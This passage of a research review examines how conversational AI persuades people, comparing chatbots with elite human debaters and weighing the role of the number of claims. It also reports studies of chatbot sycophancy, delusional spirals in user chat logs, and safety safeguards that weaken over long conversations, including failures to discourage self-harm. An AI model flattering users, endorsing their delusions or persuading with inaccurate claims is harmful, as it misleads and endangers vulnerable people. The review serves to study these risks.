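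*MERIT* (2026) describes a system that uses such memory for persuasion over years of repeated conversations. It records what was discussed in each session, how trusting and receptive the person currently is, which strategies have worked on them, and how they have made concessions. This goes beyond ordinary tailoring because the system can learn from its failed attempts with the same person. But *MERIT* builds these records for personas, which are descriptions of users, and results with personas cannot show how much the method would persuade real people.

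Other research suggests that assistants often use their memory badly. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found widespread irrational personalisation, in which a model applies stored preferences where they don't belong. Making the model reason about whether a memory is relevant fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two further benchmarks. Both test for sycophancy, and one also tests whether details from one part of a user's life leak into conversations about another.

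These benchmarks judge the quality of an assistant's replies, so they don't measure whether memory makes it more persuasive. Clumsy use of memory could weaken an argument, as the analogies seem to have done in the flood experiment. Developers want assistants to get better at choosing which memories to use because that makes them more helpful in ordinary use, but it would also make the same memories more useful to a persuader.

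### One person's vulnerability

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring moves nearly everyone very slightly, or that it moves one person in a hundred by 43 points and has no effect on the other 99. The second case would be far more worrying if that one person were lonely, in debt or in a mental health crisis.

The writer of a news story about suicide does not know which readers it might endanger. An assistant with information about someone's fears and losses could, in principle, choose the argument that person would find hardest to resist. This would be a different type of risk from a slightly more persuasive leaflet, because the system would find vulnerable people rather than reach them by chance.

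There is little evidence yet on whether this happens. Hackenburg and Margetts looked for groups that were especially responsive to tailored messages and found no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, though tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people. But vulnerabilities such as a recent bereavement occur in all of these groups, and the model had no information about them. Personality is a little closer to a vulnerability, and the results of Matz and colleagues vary by trait, with fairly consistent effects for openness and extraversion and none for agreeableness. However, those results show preferences among adverts, which are not vulnerabilities.

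The large political experiments could provide a first test with little extra work. If tailoring strongly affects a few people, ratings should vary more among people who received tailored arguments than among those who did not, even if the averages are close. The researchers have made their materials public, but their published estimates of personalisation are averages. A wider spread would not identify who was affected or why, because nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to the untailored version. The test would also be limited to policy topics such as facial recognition, where few people have a painful history that an AI could exploit. Deliberately exploiting people's fears or grief in an experiment would be unethical, so evidence of that harm would have to come mainly from records of real conversations.

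## Rebuttal and the amount of information

A chatbot can answer each person's objections, but it also supplies far more facts than most leaflets, and either could explain its influence. Which one does matters because a long enough text could contain the same facts but could not address every reader's objections.

### Why answering objections might help or backfire

People often resist an argument by thinking of objections to it. Suppose a shopkeeper reads an article saying that a new bus lane will bring more customers to her street. She thinks of the customers who buy heavy goods and need to park, finds nothing about them in the article and keeps her opinion. If she raises the point with a chatbot, it can suggest loading bays or describe what happened to similar shops elsewhere. She then has to accept the answer, find fault with it or think of another objection.

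Rebuttal can also provoke resistance. People may become defensive when they notice that someone wants to change their mind, and a poor answer can make their objection look stronger.

*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) tested rebuttals on attitudes to genetically modified organisms. Telling people that scientists agree these organisms are safe improved attitudes, and rebutting the most common objections improved them much more. People with the most negative attitudes changed the most, which is the opposite of a backlash. Some participants saw all the arguments at once, while others used a chatbot to select the ones that mattered to them, and the study found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The chatbot let people consult a stock of arguments but not hold a dialogue, so this result does not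 rule out a benefit from live replies. It does show that rebuttal works in a static text when the writer can predict the objections.

In the first of their two experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues looked for signs of resistance. Their standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. Belief fell by 9.1 points when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the exchange as a debate. Neither result differed clearly from the standard dialogue, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of persuasion. The results are therefore compatible with *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

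### Deep canvassing

The best-known human precedent is deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long conversations with voters, usually on the doorstep. They ask about people's views and listen without judging before making their own case. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) notes that doorstep canvassing has durably changed attitudes to transgender rights and immigration.

Deep canvassing is a precedent for persuasion through dialogue, but not really for rebuttal. Canvassers try to avoid provoking counterarguments, whereas the chatbots in most persuasion experiments answer them with evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models told to draw out people's views before arguing, in imitation of deep canvassing, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

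Careful listening may not make human conversations more persuasive either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, in which adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own study, human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or open questions in 71% of conversations, and these were no more persuasive than conversations based on facts.

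### Counting claims

If listening does not explain why dialogue persuades, information may. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this by counting the fact-checkable claims in 91,000 persuasive conversations. A language model made the counts, which correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

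Among the eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies, those that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of support (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The instruction to use facts and evidence produced the most claims. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and strategy, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for general use.

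The study randomly assigned the instructions in these conversations but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model choose better arguments or sound more certain. Another result suggests that something besides the number of claims matters. Having a second model choose among draft replies made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

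Newer models seem to make more claims without being specifically told to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same persuasion instructions on a subset of the same issues and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier conversations. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but this was not a controlled comparison.

### AI against champion debaters

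Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

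The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, a lot of help. More than 1,100 people competed in a persuasion tournament, and about the top tenth qualified for the main experiment. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies everyone would argue for and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

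| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Rise in support compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
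| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average, so the AI's lead was not due to a few weak opponents. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

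For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained 54% more claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. The gap between the debaters and the AI shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points when measured against the AI in the same experiment each time. The table gives the first gap as 4.6 because it compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.

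### Slowing the AI down

The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to keep its messages to about the same length as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, although its conversations lasted nearly the same number of turns. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI.

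People could still raise objections with the slowed AI and get replies, so back-and-forth alone cannot explain the unrestricted AI's lead. But the restriction changed more than the number of claims, because a 50-word message has less room to answer an objection fully and a 92-second delay gives the reader time to think of another. People rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but those ratings fell only about half as much.

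To test the explanation more broadly, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the average effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation between the groups (R² = 0.89) when measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. Because this fit is based on 13 averages, it is weak evidence of how well the number of claims predicts one person's response. Other differences between the groups may also account for some of the variation, since world champions and ordinary members of the public differ in much more than how many facts they cite.

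One comparison does not fit the pattern well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, which implies a new total of four or five. The coached debaters were about as persuasive as the slowed AI, despite making fewer than half as many claims. If only quantity mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, they estimated that the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval −0.1 to 3.0), or 0.9 points less persuasive excluding the slowed AI. Chance could explain either figure, but the debaters may well have chosen their facts better.

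### Donations and fading effects

Rating a policy costs participants nothing, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) came mostly from larger gifts and partly from more people giving.

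The result shows that the AI's advantage extends to a small real decision, although canvassers who normally talk to people face to face had to type. It offers little support for the claim-density explanation, because the AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves but nobody varied how many it gave. People also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had persuaded them, so the ratings do not identify information as the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action than at changing opinions.

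In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people re-rated their proposals five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

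The AI kept about a seventh of its initial effect and the humans about a twentieth. Both shares are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the AI's influence was shallower, as it might be if its long, rapid messages had left people too little time to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so in that case the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'.

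The effects of conspiracy dialogues seem to last longer. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that belief fell by about 20% on average and that the effect remained two months later. A corrected belief about whether an event happened may be more stable than an opinion about a policy, which people continue to hear argued from both sides. The follow-up periods also differ, so the comparison is loose.

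### Taking the facts out

In the experiments with debaters, the AI had less room for facts. Costello and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling an AI not to use them. In one version of their first experiment, GPT-4 had to persuade people without evidence, reasoning or counterarguments, though it still told them that their theory was false.

Exchanging messages with an AI that disagrees but gives no reasons seems to reduce belief very little. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue. After adjustment for people's first ratings, the difference was 7.2 points (2.8 to 11.4). Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard dialogue. The 3.8 points may overstate the effect, because this experiment had no control group to show how far belief would have fallen anyway.

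However, the instruction for the version without facts also ruled out rebuttal, and the model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to consider those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. The result shows that the combination of evidence and rebuttal is essential, but not how much each contributes.

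In another version, the AI was told to be as brief as possible while remaining persuasive. Its conversations averaged 588 words and 17.7 claims, compared with 1,226 words and 26.2 claims in the standard dialogue. The AI kept most of its evidence and cut the friendly remarks. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard dialogue, although chance could explain the difference. In a third version, the AI was told to inform people and not to persuade them. It also cut the friendly remarks, and belief fell about as much as in the standard dialogue.

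### Number or relevance

These results appear to conflict. Shorter messages with fewer claims eliminated the AI's advantage over the debaters, but did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness in the conspiracy dialogues. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence, not on the volume of facts.

Part of the explanation is that the two cuts in the number of claims differ in size. The slowed AI made about two-thirds fewer claims, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. If the missing claims account for the whole loss, and if the effect is logarithmic in the number of claims, each halving of that number reduces the effect by about 2.6 points. The brief conspiracy dialogues contained only a third fewer claims, which should have reduced the effect by about 1.5 points. An experiment that can reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points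 would usually miss that. The confidence interval for the brief version runs from 1.5 points worse than the standard dialogue to 6.9 points better, so the predicted loss lies at its edge. The results are weak evidence against the claim-density account and don't refute it.

The version without facts doesn't settle the matter either. It made about seven claims per conversation, few of them specific. By the same rule, a drop from 26 claims to seven would reduce the effect by about 5 points, which is well within the margin of error of the observed 7.2. It could therefore have failed because it made too few claims, lacked relevant ones or offered no rebuttal. These calculations assume that conspiracy beliefs respond to claims as policy opinions do, which nobody has shown.

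The number of claims and their relevance may also work together. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive: each claim may add a little, people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. In the third case, quantity substitutes for knowing what the person cares about. An AI that argues for a policy without knowing why someone opposes it has to try many facts, while one that starts from a believer's own evidence can address the weak point directly.

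This would explain why the conspiracy dialogues needed fewer claims, and perhaps why each claim the debaters made had more effect. It would also give rebuttal a role in the claim-density account, since the persuader can use an objection to choose which fact to supply next. If so, cutting the number of claims should reduce persuasion more when the AI doesn't know the person's reasons than when it does. No experiment has yet varied both the number of claims and whether the AI knows those reasons.

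### The missing comparison

To separate the effect of information from that of dialogue, an experiment would need a static text with as many claims as the conversation. The 200-word messages in the earlier comparisons were too short for this. The unrestricted AI in the debating experiments made roughly one claim every 50 words, so a 200-word message would contain only about four. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points, then even if rebuttal added nothing, a conversation with slightly more than twice as many claims as a message would have a 3-point lead, which is about what the earlier experiments found.

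The small experiment by Alavi and colleagues on recycling and public transport did match the core facts between the chatbot and essay groups. After the session, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. But those percentages represent only 11 and 4 people, and the participants judged their own change of mind. In both groups, 29% said they were more likely to act.

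Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, come closest at a useful scale. Shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, they gave 5,432 registered voters either prebunking material, which refutes false election rumours before people meet them in full, or material on a neutral subject. Some voters read an article, while others talked with a chatbot that presented the article's arguments, asked for a reaction and answered questions. Everyone then read two real published articles that made the false claims.

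Prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. The article and the chatbot performed comparably. This suggests that most of the effect came from the information rather than the format, but the comparison is weak because only 624 people were in the article groups. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.3 points between the formats, about as large as the whole effect. The chatbot could also add facts when people asked questions, so the number of claims was not strictly equal.

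If a dialogue were still more persuasive than a static text with the same claims, rebuttal or some other part of the exchange would explain the difference. The section on testing persuasive capability describes how to build this comparison.

### True and false claims

If the number of claims persuades people, it matters whether the claims are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 81% of claims were more accurate than not, but the most persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of methods that they expected to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

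Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. The researchers found no sign that false claims had an extra persuasive effect once they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

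False claims can do harm even if they are no more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Both accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with feeling that one had learned a lot. The study did not randomly assign true and false claims, so these are only associations, but they suggest that people in a fast conversation rarely notice errors.

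An AI can be persuasive without sacrificing accuracy. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the AI's claims in the original conspiracy dialogues to be accurate and none to be false. In the debating experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

Errors in a conversation are harder for other people to correct than errors in an article. Thousands of readers see the same false sentence in a newspaper, and any of them can complain or publish a correction. When a chatbot makes 37 claims to one person in 15 minutes, that person may be the only one who sees them. The person could ask the chatbot for evidence, but the answer would come from the same system that made the claims.

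## Agreement and feedback in long conversations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the AI a goal, such as raising support for a policy. A chatbot might also change someone's beliefs without one, by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. If sycophancy can strengthen a belief that nobody set out to promote, dialogue carries a different type of risk from persuasion, as the argument's fourth premise holds.

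The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. Suppose a man who has slept badly for weeks tells a chatbot that his neighbours are recording him, and it replies that his suspicion makes sense. He feels surer and mentions a van he saw outside. The conversation now contains both his suspicion and the chatbot's agreement, so the next reply is likely to treat the van as another clue. He stops talking about it with his sister, who would have disagreed. A similar loop could develop for someone who says they want to die if a chatbot accepted their view that nothing can get better.

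| Step | Static text | Online forum | Another person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person voices a fear or belief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, at any hour |
| A reply affirms it | Only if the text happens to agree | Yes, though other members may object | Yes | Yes |
| The person grows surer and says more | Surer, but cannot reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The history shapes the next reply | No | Partly, as members come and go | Yes | Yes |
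| Outside correction drops away | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A static text cannot complete the feedback loop because it cannot respond to what the reader thinks. Another person can, and psychiatrists call a delusion that two people share and reinforce *folie à deux*. But a friend gets tired, has other things to do and may become worried, while a chatbot is available all night and may keep agreeing.

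### How often chatbots agree

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The team also collected 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers, according to a vote of other users, had behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. That is a high rate, although the human rate was zero only because the team had chosen posts that people condemned.

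Users tend to prefer sycophantic replies. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated them about 9% higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

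Developers can reduce sycophancy with a written instruction, but this can make the model less popular. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini factual questions and then had a simulated user repeatedly push for a different answer. Without special instructions, the model was 59.6% accurate under this pressure. Telling it to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, but participants in a separate study found that version less respectful and less satisfying to talk to.

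### What agreement does to confidence

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. A sycophantic chatbot left them feeling 1.03 points more in the right than a non-sycophantic one did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

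These results show that agreement can increase confidence without a dialogue. The single reply had the larger effect, although people may hold firmer views about a real conflict than an imagined one. Telling people that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no clear difference, so the same words from a friend might have had the same effect.

Every group received a reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

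A chatbot can also mislead people through the examples it chooses. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this with Bayes' rule, which states how much evidence should change a belief. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, p(h|d), is proportional to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, p(d|h), multiplied by how likely the hypothesis seemed before, p(h). The rule works if the evidence comes from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot produces examples that fit the user's current guess, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

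Suppose two explanations seem equally likely, and each makes its own typical examples four times as likely as the other does. A user who guesses the first explanation and receives three of its typical examples should reach odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98% confidence. But a user who guessed the second would receive examples that fit that one and become just as sure. The share of users who are right stays at half. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, evidence that fits each user's guess makes individuals more certain but on average brings the group no closer to the truth.

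They tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1-Chat. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of two further rounds, the chatbot supplied another sequence. When it drew sequences at random from those that followed the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it. When the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a version told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the random group, but far too few to explain a fivefold difference.

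Flattery alone did not seem to be the problem. A version told to praise participants' thinking, with no instructions on which sequences to show, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, no worse than the ordinary chatbot's. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reached a similar conclusion about politics in three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused this effect, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, so a developer who removed only the compliments would leave the more harmful part in place.

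Making a chatbot truthful might not be enough to prevent false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even this user by choosing which true things to mention.

The evidence is less clear when people discuss everyday opinions. Naveed and Fain had 200 people talk with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about topics such as a four-day working week. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but people who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

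### How the history steers the next reply

A chatbot's earlier agreement becomes part of the input for its next reply. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real conversation history from 38 users. Agreement tended to rise, and it rose most when the model had a stored profile of the user (by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was artificial and unrelated to the user.

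The most direct evidence on the full feedback loop between user and chatbot comes from people who say that chatbots harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such people. Where the model was known, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. All of the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had made a great scientific discovery. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, although people who were already attached to the chatbot would probably have talked for longer anyway.

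Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used largely the same logs to estimate who was influencing whom. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. In the team's statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this influence fades with every turn. For each type of influence, the table shows how much remains after one further turn, calculated from the published decay rates, and how much it added on average across the conversations. The average is in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

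| Influence | Initial strength | Left after one turn | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 22% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 42% | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on the user | 1.01 | 75% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on the chatbot | 1.25 | 76% | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to keep the delusion going. An average contribution of 1.09 roughly triples the odds. If this is right, a chatbot needs both to avoid a bad first reply and to be able to change course after giving one.

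The analysis cannot establish cause, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse, but one message can predict another without causing it. For example, if a conversation stays on one delusion for an hour, both sides will keep mentioning it. The labelling model also read the three messages before each one it labelled, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. Everyone in the sample had been harmed, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how often similar conversations end well.

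### Whether safeguards hold, and whether newer models do better

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this with 589 real conversation histories from 18 users, taken from the same logs. They gave each model a history up to one of the user's messages and had another language model judge its reply. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers included the 350 preceding messages. Those messages contained no new request, so a test that uses only the end of a conversation can miss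 this failure.

OpenAI's newer models did much better on most measures. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or implying that it was conscious, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. In the conversations that tested for responses to self-harm or violence, GPT-5.4 discouraged it in 63.2% of replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. But newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-4o showed more delusion-related behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%), and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). Developers have since released stronger models, which these results do not cover.

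Comparing new models with the original transcripts exaggerates their improvement, because the researchers had picked out the worst conversations. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate of delusion-related behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts. But the test may be too harsh on the newer models, because they had to continue conversations that an older chatbot had already led astray, and they might never have reached that point themselves.

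Simulated users avoid this problem because the tested model produces every reply. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) takes models through 16 scripted cases of 12 turns in which a delusion gradually builds. It scores whether the model confirms the delusion, helps the user act on it or intervenes, and includes an example of a model that stays firm and repeatedly directs the user to help. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses a similar design in which the AI itself becomes part of the delusion. Another simulation, *AI Psychosis* (2026), suggests a partial remedy, since delusional language grew substantially less when the model received, before replying, a score for how delusional the user's latest message was. It is unknown whether real users would respond as the simulated ones did.

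OpenAI also reports improvements. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the company rated an updated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A system already 95% reliable could not improve that much, so the later test must have been harder. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

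The same update lets ChatGPT keep short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious danger and carry them into new conversations. On tests that spanned several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant gave 39% more safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. So memory can make a chatbot more cautious as well as more agreeable.

### Weeks of use and other people

The last step of the loop, in which people get less correction from others, has the weakest support. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point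 scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

Someone who sees their family every day could still get less correction on a particular subject if they don't bring it up. In a separate experiment by the same team, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, and expected it to take more effort for a friend or relative to understand them.

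A larger trial measured the effect of a chatbot's warmth separately from the effect of repeated conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with one of the versions every weekday. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. But these versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month.

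The relationship-seeking style had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Participants in the trial felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, whereas those in Ibrahim and colleagues' American study felt more understood. The studies used different chatbots and questions, so neither trend is safe to generalise.

Another month-long trial is harder to interpret. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for 28 days, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that loneliness fell slightly on average, but so did time spent with other people. There was no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. People who talked for longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, according to the summary of the trial in *A Longitudinal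 Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers had not assigned how long people talked, so this may be because lonely people talked more.

### Who turns to chatbots, and when

The same problem affects nearly all the clinical evidence. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that many people turned to chatbots when they were already isolated or distressed and other support seemed inadequate. Illness can also cause heavy use. Someone in a manic episode may sleep very little and talk for hours to anyone who will listen, which could explain thousands of messages in the weeks before a hospital admission.

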